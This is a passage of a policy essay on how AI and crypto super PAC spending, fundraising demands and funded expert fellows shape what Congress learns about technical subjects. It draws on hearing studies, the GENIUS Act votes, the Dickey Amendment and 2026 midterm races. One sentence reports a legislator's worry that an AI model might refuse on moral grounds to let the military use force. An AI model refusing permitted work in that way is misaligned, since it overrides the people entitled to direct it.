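| Membership associations | 9.4% | Larger share |
| Corporations | 8.9% | Smaller share |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | Smaller share |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | Larger share |
| Labour unions | 2.3% | Larger share |

Their explanation is that a committee chair who has introduced a bill wants to build a case for it and find out who will object. Before introducing one, the chair has no position to defend and more reason to listen to experts. If so, a committee learns most of what it will learn about the technical side of AI before its chair commits to a bill, and a network that gets the chair to commit sooner may shorten that stage.

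Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical the testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and evidence, a much cruder method than Esterling's sentence-by-sentence coding. Agency officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, so the choice of witness changes the mix of information only modestly.

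Inviting a scientist to testify also doesn't ensure serious questioning. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, compares members' questions to different witnesses between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning researchers than other witnesses, particularly when the researchers came from think tanks or the issue was polarised. Republicans did so more than Democrats, and they engaged less analytically, especially with university scholars. If election spending makes AI a partisan subject, researchers who testify about it will probably face more grandstanding and get fewer questions.

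The records on AI are thinner. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. The witness list is more mixed than Leach's description of the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. At the first five hearings, eight of the 17 witnesses worked for technology companies, and three of those eight ran small firms that make or detect synthetic media. Leach also classifies two professors as partly from industry. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so a witness's affiliation isn't a reliable guide to what they will argue.

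Leach also observes, more worryingly, that senators repeated the witnesses' hopes without their caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach illustrates the pattern with quotations but doesn't count how often it happened. A technically trained aide could prevent such mistakes.

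Nobody seems to have counted the witnesses at all the AI hearings of 2025 and 2026. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four hearings in one week of September 2025. The one on preemption, before a House Judiciary subcommittee, shows why a simple count might mislead. All four people on the witness list in House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) came from think tanks or universities, so Ban and colleagues would class them as research witnesses. But the three Republicans called all argued for preemption, and the chair expected to move on to a bill soon afterwards, so the hearing looks more like an effort to build a case than to explore the subject.

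Legislators may learn better in less formal meetings. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) carries a news report of a House subcommittee's roundtable that April. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about pornographic images made with someone's likeness, and a third feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the military use force. We can't tell from the report what any of them learned, but the range of subjects suggests how much a single aide would have to cover.

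### Hours spent raising money

Fundraising leaves members of Congress less time for other work, but the best-known source for the claim that it takes up half their working day is a recommended schedule, not a record of how they spent their time. The House Democrats' campaign committee showed the schedule on a slide to newly elected members after the 2012 election, and HuffPost published it in January 2013. The model day in Washington included four hours of calls to donors and two hours for committee work and the House floor. The advice came from people whose job was to get members to raise money, and the slide doesn't show how many members followed it.

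Members' own accounts are hardly better evidence. In 2016, Representative David Jolly, a Florida Republican, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that his party had expected him to raise $18,000 a day. Jolly was promoting a bill to ban members from asking for donations themselves, so he had a reason to pick a striking figure. A 2013 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation and the Society for Human Resource Management gave a lower estimate. House members reported working about 70 hours a week when in Washington and spending 17 percent of that time, or about 12 hours, on political and campaign work. Only 25 members took part, and they had good reason to understate the figure. All three sources are at least ten years old. They support the view that fundraising takes many hours a week, but not any particular number.

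Legislators spend little of their fundraising time on super PACs. A candidate may appear at a super PAC's event and ask for modest donations, but Leading the Future got most of its money from a handful of people who didn't need a call from a candidate. A member with a super PAC network's support might even make fewer fundraising calls and have more time to read.

A member whom a super PAC attacks, or might attack, may have to spend more time raising money. Suppose a member wants to raise $1 million to answer hostile advertising, each call takes five minutes, and one call in five brings in $1,000. The member would need to make 5,000 calls, which would take about 417 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks. This overstates the burden, because candidates pay less than super PACs for television time close to an election and can also raise money by email. But even a quarter of that time would be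 over 100 hours, which is probably more than most members spend studying AI in a year. A member who builds up a reserve in case of an attack spends the time even if no attack comes. No one has measured how much fundraising time AI-related election spending adds, and members would need to raise less if a rival network paid for their defence.

Fundraising calls would mainly take up the member's own time. Ethics rules bar aides from doing campaign work on official time, so the aide who covers AI could keep studying it while the member made calls. The calls would also change whom the member hears from, since people who can give $1,000 to a politician they have never met aren't typical voters.

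### Paying for expert staff

Donors who want legislators to understand AI can pay for expert staff instead of spending on elections. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with knowledge of AI and other new technologies in congressional offices and federal agencies. It pays many of their salaries, so an office with a fixed budget can get an expert for free. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973.

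In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon depended on money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon's fellows were working for committees that would write AI law. Critics told Politico that the foundation was using the fellows to steer Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as bias. They also said the resulting rules could favour leading developers, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Horizon replied that it is nonpartisan and takes no positions on policy, and that its funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. The offices where fellows work choose them and direct their work.

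The industry has done something similar. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows whom the scientific society had placed in Senate offices. The society likewise said the companies had no part in selecting them.

Both replies address direct control, which is easier to rebut than indirect influence. A funder can affect what Congress hears without speaking to a fellow, by choosing to fund specialists in AI rather than housing, or by backing a programme that attracts applicants with certain worries. But unlike a lobbyist, a fellow works for the office, can tell the member that a friendly group's amendment is badly drafted, and is there when someone has to decide what counts as an incident. The fellow's work is a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, except that the office directs it.

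Placing fellows in congressional offices is also cheap. If a fellow costs $100,000 a year, the $125 million that Leading the Future said it raised in half a year would pay for 1,250 fellows for a year, more than two for every member of Congress. But most fellows leave after a year or so, and the office loses their knowledge unless it can find the money to hire them.

### Expert staff and the quality of oversight

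Several studies suggest that better-staffed legislatures have more control over those they oversee. Bolton and Thrower (2016), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, studied presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff, presidents who faced a hostile Congress issued more orders. After Congress built up its staff, presidents in the same position issued fewer, presumably because Congress could better resist them. Much else changed in American government around the same time, so staffing may explain only part of the change.

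Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, compared state laws on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Legislatures with more capacity, which they measured by legislators' pay, wrote more detailed instructions to the agencies that ran it. Legislators face a similar choice about how much detail to put in laws on frontier AI. A statehouse with hardly any staff that orders developers to report "serious incidents" will struggle to write a good definition of the term. It can leave the definition to an agency or copy one from a lobbyist.

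Staff experience seems to matter as well as staff numbers. Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman (2020) found that House members with more experienced legislative aides get further with their bills, which makes the turnover figures more troubling. Part of the reason may be that capable members attract and keep good aides, and the finding is about passing bills rather than overseeing companies.

None of these studies measured technical training, and they examined oversight of presidents and agencies, whose funding Congress can cut. An AI developer doesn't depend on Congress for its budget and knows far more about its models than any committee does, so technical expertise might matter more in overseeing AI developers. Researchers could test this with existing records. For members who hired an aide or took on a fellow with a background in AI, they could measure how the members' hearing questions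 changed after the specialist arrived, and compare that with the change among similar colleagues who had no such help.

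## Earlier single-issue spenders: cryptocurrency and guns

Cryptocurrency companies and the gun lobby were spending money on congressional races before either AI network existed. Both are single-issue spenders, which support or oppose candidates of any party based on one policy field. Most accounts of them focus on votes. Their effect on what legislators know is harder to trace and seems to differ. Crypto companies spent heavily while Congress was learning about a new technical subject, whereas the gun lobby helped stop the government from funding research that legislators on either side could have used.

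### Fairshake's method

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, gets most of its money from the exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz is another large donor. *Compounding Risk* (Schaffzin, Hanna and Freed, 2026) reports that between 2023 and early 2026, Fairshake transferred $63.4 million to Protect Progress, its affiliate for Democrats, and $55.5 million to Defend American Jobs, its affiliate for Republicans. Leading the Future has the same structure, and one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also a spokesman for Fairshake (Fortune, 2025).

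Fairshake raises a very large sum early and does so publicly. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* put the three committees' total at $102 million early in the 2024 race, the third most of any super PAC operation. Axios' *GOP to crypto* reported that in 2026 Fairshake held $165 million and for months would not say where it would spend it, which annoyed Republicans who wanted help. As in the threat models, such a reserve can influence members before the committee spends anything.

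Fairshake then attacks a few prominent people. In 2024, it spent about $10 million to keep Katie Porter, a progressive House member, out of California's Senate race. Mueller (2025) reported in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* that Porter favoured strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto. One crypto advocate told Mueller that such choices were meant to build a "mystique". If Fairshake can attack members who have said nothing about crypto, staying silent no longer protects them, and the easiest way to protect themselves is to agree publicly with the industry.

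Fairshake owes some of its reputation to choosing easy races. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 congressional races its committees entered in 2024 also had spending from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. People who knew Fairshake's deliberations said it joined some races because it expected to win them, which Fairshake denied. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A legislator's office that knows only the overall win rate, about 91 percent, will overestimate the danger Fairshake poses.

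The advertisements rarely mention crypto, although members of Congress know who paid for them. Voters therefore learn little about crypto from the advertisements, and candidates rarely have to explain or defend a view on how to regulate it.

In 2024, the crypto committees spent more than $134 million on federal races. Their largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised the industry. Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who won. Fairshake claimed credit, but Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points and Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown might well have lost even without the crypto advertising.

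Brown ran again in 2026 with a milder position on crypto. The industry still spent $64 million on the race, and Brown won. Other critics could reasonably conclude that softening their position won't protect them from such spending, but that they can win despite it. White argues that the committees' leverage in Congress comes largely from members' fear of them, which this result should reduce.

The 2024 race also shows that when spending affects who wins, its effect on what the legislature knows may not match one's view of the policy. Brown had years of experience with banking law. Moreno had founded a company that used blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, to handle car titles. Replacing Brown with Moreno probably gave the Senate more knowledge of the technology but less of what happens when financial firms fail.

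### The GENIUS Act votes

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal framework for stablecoins, with votes from 102 House Democrats. Schaffzin and colleagues found that every winner Fairshake had supported in 2024 voted to advance it. This is weak evidence that Fairshake persuaded them, because it picks candidates who already support the industry.

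In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some House Democrats voted yes and others no. They traced money from donors with clear ties to crypto, covering the 2022 election cycle through July 2025, and used software to link records that listed one donor under several names or employers. Each member's total combined hard money with super PAC advertising on the member's behalf, and advertising made up about two-thirds of the money in the data. More than a fifth of the Democrats received nothing, and 80 percent received less than $100,000.

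They then ran a logistic regression on the votes of 212 Democrats. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes vote, meaning the probability of a yes, p, divided by the probability of a no:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × Hispanic share of district + b₂ × share of high-income households + b₃ × first ideology score + b₄ × second ideology score + b₅ × crypto money

They fitted the same equation to votes on the Clarity Act, a broader bill to divide oversight of digital assets between two financial regulators. The bill passed the House with 78 Democratic votes.

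| Predictor | Size of increase | Change in odds of a yes, GENIUS | Change in odds of a yes, Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto money | $1,000 | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| Households with incomes over $200,000 | 1 percentage point | +6.6% | +7.4% |
| Hispanic share of district | 1 percentage point | +2.8% | +3.0% |
| Ideology, first score (left to right) | 0.01 | +10.5% | +10.3% |
| Ideology, second score | 0.01 | +4.7% | +5.5% |

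The Hispanic share surprised Ferguson and colleagues. They suggest that it reflects the industry's claim that stablecoins make it cheaper for immigrants to send money home.

The 0.2 percent increase in the odds for each $1,000 compounds. Suppose one Democrat has a 48 percent chance of voting for the GENIUS Act, about the average for the group. The odds are 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92. A second Democrat is identical except for having benefited from $50,000 more in crypto money, which multiplies the odds by 1.002 fifty times, or by 1.105 in total. The second Democrat's odds are 1.02, which is a 50.5 percent chance of voting yes. So an extra $50,000 is associated with a difference of about 2.5 percentage points (between 2 and 3, since the published coefficient is rounded). For an extra $1 million, the same arithmetic gives a chance of 87 percent, but that estimate depends on a few unusual members and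 assumes that each extra $1,000 counts as much as the first.

These results don't show that giving a member $50,000 would have raised the chance of a yes vote by 2.5 points. Fairshake used ratings from Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase backs, to help choose whom to support, so Democrats who already liked the industry would have attracted more of Fairshake's money. The ideology scores adjust for how conservative a member is in general, which is a poor guide to their views on stablecoins. The money data run to the end of July, about two weeks after the House voted, so a little of the money may have been a reward for voting yes.

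Ferguson and colleagues used a stronger design in an earlier study of banking rules. It followed Democrats who voted for the Dodd-Frank reforms and later voted to weaken them, so it could compare each member's later votes with their earlier ones. The team acknowledges that the crypto study lacks this advantage and that variables they did not examine may have affected the results.

They found that members' margins of victory did not help predict their votes. If fear of attack advertising in a general election had moved many Democrats, those in close seats should have been more likely to vote yes. Fear of a primary challenge could still have mattered.

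### What members learned about crypto

Votes alone don't show what members knew about crypto, and the other evidence is patchy.

Congress knew little about cryptocurrency at first. In 2022, Senators Cynthia Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a wide-ranging crypto bill, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported Gillibrand saying that colleagues were worried about the markets whether or not they understood the bill. They had reason to worry, because a multibillion-dollar stablecoin, a large hedge fund and a major lender had all failed within months.

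By mid-2025, four Republican senators, including Lummis and Moreno, had published a draft of their own cryptocurrency market bill along with a formal request for information. Senator Hagerty's office (2025) described the request as covering a wide range of questions. The senators were plainly seeking detailed information, but the companies the bill would regulate had the most reason to answer and the most lawyers to prepare their responses.

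Hearings also became more specific. In July 2025, the House's tax-writing committee held one on making America the "crypto capital of the world". The title favoured the industry, but members still discussed a real technical problem. The tax code treats crypto as property and has few rules written for it, according to the House Ways and Means Committee (2025). Eleven months later, the same committee considered eight measures. *House Ways and Means Committee Considers Digital Asset Tax Legislation* (Cozen O'Connor, 2026) reports that members asked how the measures would tax rewards for helping to verify transactions and how they would treat gifts of crypto to charity. This contrast may overstate members' progress, because a hearing on written bills tends to produce narrower questions than a general one.

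The bills also grew longer. The 2022 Lummis-Gillibrand bill covered nearly the whole subject in 69 pages, while the Senate Banking Committee's 2025 draft took more than 150 pages to cover only part of it. Length is weak evidence of legislators' understanding, since lobbyists can write long bills.

The evidence is thinnest on staff. Nobody has published a count of aides hired for their knowledge of crypto before and after 2024. Congress did create subcommittees where such knowledge could build up. The House set up one on digital assets in January 2023, and the Senate Banking Committee did the same in January 2025. The senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee was Ruben Gallego of Arizona, whose 2024 campaign Fairshake's committees had supported with several million dollars of advertising.

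In Mueller (2025), *How one top crypto exec thinks about the industry’s must-pass bill*, published in September 2025, Miles Jennings, the head of policy at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund, said that the House had been working on crypto legislation for four or five years and that the Senate lacked the same "muscle memory". The Senate bill would free a category of token called "ancillary assets" from most securities rules. Crypto firms had to settle their differences over the definition themselves, and Jennings said they had made progress. An equivalent for AI would be a committee that asked developers to agree among themselves on what counts as an incident.

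### Attention or instruction

On a favourable reading of this record, the crypto industry's money forced legislators to address a neglected and difficult field, and members who had to vote on it learned more than they otherwise would have, including sceptics, who had to learn enough to object. PYMNTS reported that John Kennedy, a Republican on the Banking Committee, supported the GENIUS Act but called the market bill "a full leap" by comparison and worried that the industry had influenced it too heavily.

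The timing gives this reading only partial support. In early 2022, two years before Fairshake's large attacks, crypto bills and hearings were already multiplying weekly, according to Akin Gump's *Cryptocurrency Congressional Activity Watch* (2022). By Jennings's dates, the House's work began around 2020 or 2021. Rising prices and then major failures, above all the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, would have put crypto on the agenda anyway. But crypto donors, including FTX's founder, were also active in 2022, so the early interest did not arise entirely without donor money.

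The less favourable reading is that the industry paid to have legislators taught its own view of the subject. The GENIUS Act may be an example. It appeared to ban interest payments on stablecoins, which helped persuade the banks not to fight the bill hard. But Ferguson and colleagues point out that a major issuer was soon advertising 10 percent returns through affiliated companies that were technically separate. Either many members missed this gap when they voted, which would be a failure of technical learning, or they saw it and left it there. Ferguson and colleagues are fierce critics of the industry, but the gap is not in doubt, and banks have since lobbied Congress to close it.

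The case of Chris Pappas shows how hard it is to tell whether a legislator has learned about an issue or only come to agree with the industry. Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat, voted against two pro-crypto bills in 2024, but in 2025 Stand With Crypto raised his grade from F to A within eight months. He may have studied the subject and changed his position, or he may have been planning a Senate race with Fairshake's reserve in mind.

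The money probably did more to direct what Congress learned about crypto than to make it start learning. Members and aides learned a good deal about the problems the industry wanted solved, such as which regulator is in charge and how the tax rules apply. There is less evidence that they learned how a run on a stablecoin would unfold. These judgements rest on scattered evidence.

### How far crypto resembles AI

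Leading the Future deliberately borrowed much of its approach from Fairshake. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future's donors as drawing on the crypto industry's success in 2024. AI and cryptocurrency are alike in ways that affect how legislators learn about them. Both were new to most members and too technical for most offices. Both industries also wanted Congress to pass a law specific to them, which gives lobbyists a bill to draft and friendly members a reason to study the subject.

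In 2024, no opponent of the crypto industry had comparable money to spend on elections. Banks fought over particular clauses in legislation, and consumer groups had small budgets. On AI, a congressional office can get a second opinion on a definition from the rival donor network, so Congress as a whole should be less likely to hear only one side.

Voters also care more about AI than about crypto. Few people choose a senator based on technical crypto rules, such as the definition of an ancillary asset, but Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that voters were increasingly worried about AI's effect on energy costs and jobs. Crypto money became a liability once opponents learned to campaign against it. Juliana Stratton won the Illinois Senate primary in March 2026, despite nearly $10 million of Fairshake spending, after tying a rival to the industry's super PACs. *Crypto’s midterm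 spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that other progressive candidates did the same in their primaries.

The industry's bipartisan support was also weakening. In September 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up the Clarity Act, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). One sticking point was whether the president and other senior officials should be allowed to profit from crypto, which has little to do with how the technology works. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Fairshake's network spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats in the 2026 elections. The network also lost one of its most experienced allies, Bryan Steil, the chair of the House digital assets subcommittee,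 despite nearly $2 million of crypto spending on the race. A network that helps a few friendly legislators become specialists can lose much of that expertise if they are voted out.

### The Dickey Amendment

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun-rights group, affected research before it reached any legislator. In the early 1990s, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was funding research on gun injuries. One such study, published in 1993 by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues, found that people who kept a gun at home were about 2.7 times as likely to be killed there as similar people who did not. The NRA called the agency's work biased and campaigned to close the centre that ran it.

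Congress kept the centre but in 1996 added a sentence to the agency's budget law barring the use of injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The sentence became known as the Dickey Amendment, after Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who later said he had acted as the NRA's point person in Congress. Congress also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before, to brain injuries.

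Supporters of the amendment could reasonably object to a research agency that seemed to have a policy goal. Mark Rosenberg, who led the centre, had told a reporter that he wanted the public to see guns as it had come to see cigarettes.

Although the sentence did not ban research, officials largely stopped funding the subject because they could not tell which findings about risk would count as advocacy, and Congress had just shown that it would punish a mistake. By 2012, the agency's spending on it had fallen 96 percent, to about $100,000 a year, according to a report by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a gun-control group. Stark and Shah (2017) compared causes of death in the United States and found that gun violence received about 1.6 percent of the federal research money that its death toll would predict. Private foundations, the Justice Department and later California still paid for some studies.

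As a result, everyone had less evidence. When the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed studies of gun laws in 2018, it found little strong evidence about most of the effects it examined, including some that gun owners claim, such as that more guns in private hands deter crime. Even with good staff, a member often could not have found out whether a particular law would work.

Congress was slow to restore the money. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. In December 2019, it provided $25 million for the 2020 budget year, split between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, but left the 1996 sentence in the law. Dickey had by then publicly regretted the sentence's effect and, with Rosenberg, called for the research to resume.

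### Campaign money or organised voters

Campaign money is unlikely to explain much of what happened in 1996, even though the NRA is famous for its election spending. Super PACs did not exist then, and the law limited the NRA's PAC to giving $10,000 per candidate. In the 1994 elections, it gave candidates a little under $2 million in total. Leading the Future raised more than 25 times as much in half a year, even counting only what it reported to federal regulators.

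The NRA also had more than 3 million members, some of them in every district, who read its magazine and its grades for candidates. In 1994, shortly after Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles, Democrats lost the House, and President Bill Clinton blamed the NRA for about 20 of the defeats. Political scientists have found a smaller effect. Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua (2004) estimated that the group's endorsement helped Republican challengers in 1994 by roughly two points on average, and by more where the NRA had more members. The second finding suggests that the endorsement worked mainly by influencing voters, since its value would not depend on local membership if it worked mainly through money.

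Matthew Lacombe (2019) offers an explanation of where those voters came from. After reading decades of the NRA's editorials and gun owners' letters to newspapers, Lacombe argued that the group had spent most of a century teaching its members to see gun ownership as part of who they were. The letters echoed the editorials' language, and they urged action more often when the NRA did. A super PAC can't use money to build that kind of identity in one election cycle.

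Party control is a rival to both explanations. The Republican majority that passed the amendment had closed the Office of Technology Assessment a year earlier, with no comparable lobby demanding it. Many of its members distrusted federal research, so they may have needed little lobbying to pass the amendment. The return of the money doesn't settle the question, because by 2019 Democrats controlled the House, gun-control groups had outspent gun-rights groups in the 2018 elections, and both parties had seen students march for new gun laws.

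I would tentatively rank organised voters and party control well ahead of campaign money, but one vote in one Congress isn't enough evidence to separate their effects properly.

### Cutting off evidence about AI

Neither AI network has a membership comparable to the NRA's. Many people worry about AI, but few choose a candidate because of it. A network that wanted to restrict research would have to rely on money and lobbying, and would be working against public concern. Both networks also say they accept some safeguards, so an open campaign against research is unlikely.

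The AI industry could copy the gun lobby's use of budget restrictions more easily than its support among voters. A single sentence in a long budget law attracts far less attention than a Senate race. For instance, Congress could bar the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body that evaluates advanced models, from spending money on anything that "promotes AI regulation". Its staff would then have to guess whether reporting that a model had failed a safety test counted as promotion. The CDC's experience suggests they might stop publishing such reports without being ordered to.

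AI research would survive this better than gun research did, because companies and private donors pay for most of it. But the remaining research would come mainly from people with a stake in the results, and legislators would have no public body to check it. Developers also control access to their models and to records of what goes wrong. Gun researchers faced a similar problem starting in 2003, when Congress began restricting the release of federal data tracing guns used in crimes.

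Preemption could have a related effect, even if nobody intends it. State laws that make developers publish safety plans or report incidents produce information that any legislator can read. If Congress overrode those laws without adding its own reporting rule, everyone would lose that information, including members who favour light regulation.

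## Where the AI money went in 2025 and 2026, and what the advertisements said

The AI networks have spent on only one election, so their record is shorter than Fairshake's. Super PACs must report what they spend for or against each federal candidate, so the amounts are fairly easy to follow. It is much harder to tell whether the money changed who sits in Congress, or what anyone learned from the advertisements it bought.

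### Counting the money

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from Molly White's tracker that Stan reported two days after the election. Most other published totals are right for the dates and groups they cover. CNBC counted at least $44 million by the end of June, but only for the two main networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a total of more than $50 million for about the same date. That total probably includes smaller groups that want AI regulated, since it has nearly $28 million from their side, while CNBC counted $20 million from Public First. White's tracker stood at $55.5 million in mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). The $250 million total in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is much larger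 because it includes about $170 million from the crypto industry.

Most of the AI money went into primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them. By October 26, a week before the general election, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its final figure was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The final share may differ slightly, because the networks kept spending after that count and because it depends on which races the forecasters rated as contested.

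The observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had held back because the public had turned against AI. That is plausible, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. But a network that wants reliable allies might prefer primaries whatever the public thinks of AI. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and a few hundred thousand dollars buys a much larger share of the advertising there than in a Senate race.

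The $79 million does not include state races, where AI companies had spent more than $20 million by August. Chenoweth reports that most of this came from Meta and Google, not from the two main networks. Meta's committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas. Leading the Future also promised $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. In April, it endorsed its first candidates for state legislatures, all Republicans, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026). A few million dollars could matter more in state races than in federal ones, because state legislators have written most of the country's AI laws and far less money is usually spent on their elections.

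The total also leaves out most issue advertising by nonprofits. Public filings show how much a committee spent on a candidate, but little about which firms made the advertisements or shaped their message. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a Campaign Legal Center complaint alleging that Leading the Future's two party arms had each sent over 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies.

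### New York's 12th District

At least a quarter of the $79 million went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, for retiring Representative Jerry Nadler's seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, was one of many candidates.

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $8.2 million against Bores. That was more than half of what it had spent on all races by late July, according to figures compiled by Duong, a researcher at a group that campaigns for tighter financial rules.

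Estimates of the spending in support of Bores range from $13 million to $19 million. Rogelberg's $19 million covers all the super PACs that supported him over AI safety, presumably including one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. The $13 million figure fits better with a count that WYSU (2026) reported the day before the primary. By then, Public First's super PACs had spent $16.6 million on all their congressional races, including more than $3 million on other contests. Late spending could account for the rest of the gap.

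One early advertisement against Bores attacked the state's AI law as part of a "chaotic patchwork", according to Michigan Public. Think Big's better-known attacks were about immigration. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* quotes one in which the narrator says "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. The company was Palantir, where Bores had been a data scientist. Bores says he quit over its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backs Leading the Future.

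Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, answered that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat because Bores had stood up to them before. It also accused the billionaires of supporting immigration raids. A voter who saw both advertisements would have learned that both sides disliked the raids, but nothing about what an AI safety law should require.

On June 23, Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, a few thousand votes ahead of Bores, who came second. Lasher, another state legislator, had been expected to win and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Leading the Future's attacks may not have decided the race.

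Lasher had also co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million to defeat another candidate, who also supported AI regulation.

Bores's loss may have mattered more for what Congress knows than for how it votes, though no one can show that the money caused it. Bores had worked with data professionally and spent months negotiating the details of an AI law. If Lasher votes much as Bores would have, the result changed little in policy, but the House missed the chance to gain a member who could have questioned developers about their tests without much help from an aide.

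Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that advocates for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. He argued that the backlash had nearly won Bores a seat in Congress. Calvin has an interest in persuading politicians that such attacks fail. Bores also benefited from at least $13 million in spending by his supporters, so his rise is poor evidence that being attacked helps a candidate. A legislator without such well-funded support could have fared very differently.

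### Illinois and South Carolina

Both networks also spent money on a House primary in Illinois in March. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former House member who pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him, though Rogelberg describes the New York race as the only one in which the networks fought each other. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won the nomination. In another Illinois district, Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, also a former House member, who won.

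The advertisements for Jackson and Bean praised their votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Both had left the House long before it began debating AI, so the advertisements could have said little about their records on the subject. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that both networks' committees opposed progressive candidates who called for relatively heavy regulation of AI. Public First therefore does not simply support whoever would regulate the industry most.

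Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham. White put the spending at nearly $4.1 million, and Stan put it at $4.8 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, had already reported $4.5 million in late October, so White's tracker may omit some committees or late reports. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

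Despite the nickname, AI money may not be why Graham lost. Republicans also lost Senate races that night in Texas, where White lists no AI spending, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, so something else was clearly hurting Republican candidates. The network needed allies in Congress as they were becoming scarce, and it seems to have taken a chance on a seat that Republicans usually win. Rouhandeh wrote that it had not chosen Graham for being an outstanding champion of AI.

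### What the advertisements were about

Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, ran an advertisement introducing Chris Gober to Texas voters as a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune found that the advertisement's only reference to technology was a mention of investment in Texas to "defeat China". Another advertisement promised that Jessica Steinmann, also a Texas Republican, would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

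Public First did much the same. It spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic House member from North Carolina, with an advertisement that presented her as a fighter against immigration raids and Trump. The advertisement did not mention her seat on a House task force on AI or the proposed data centre that was dividing her district.

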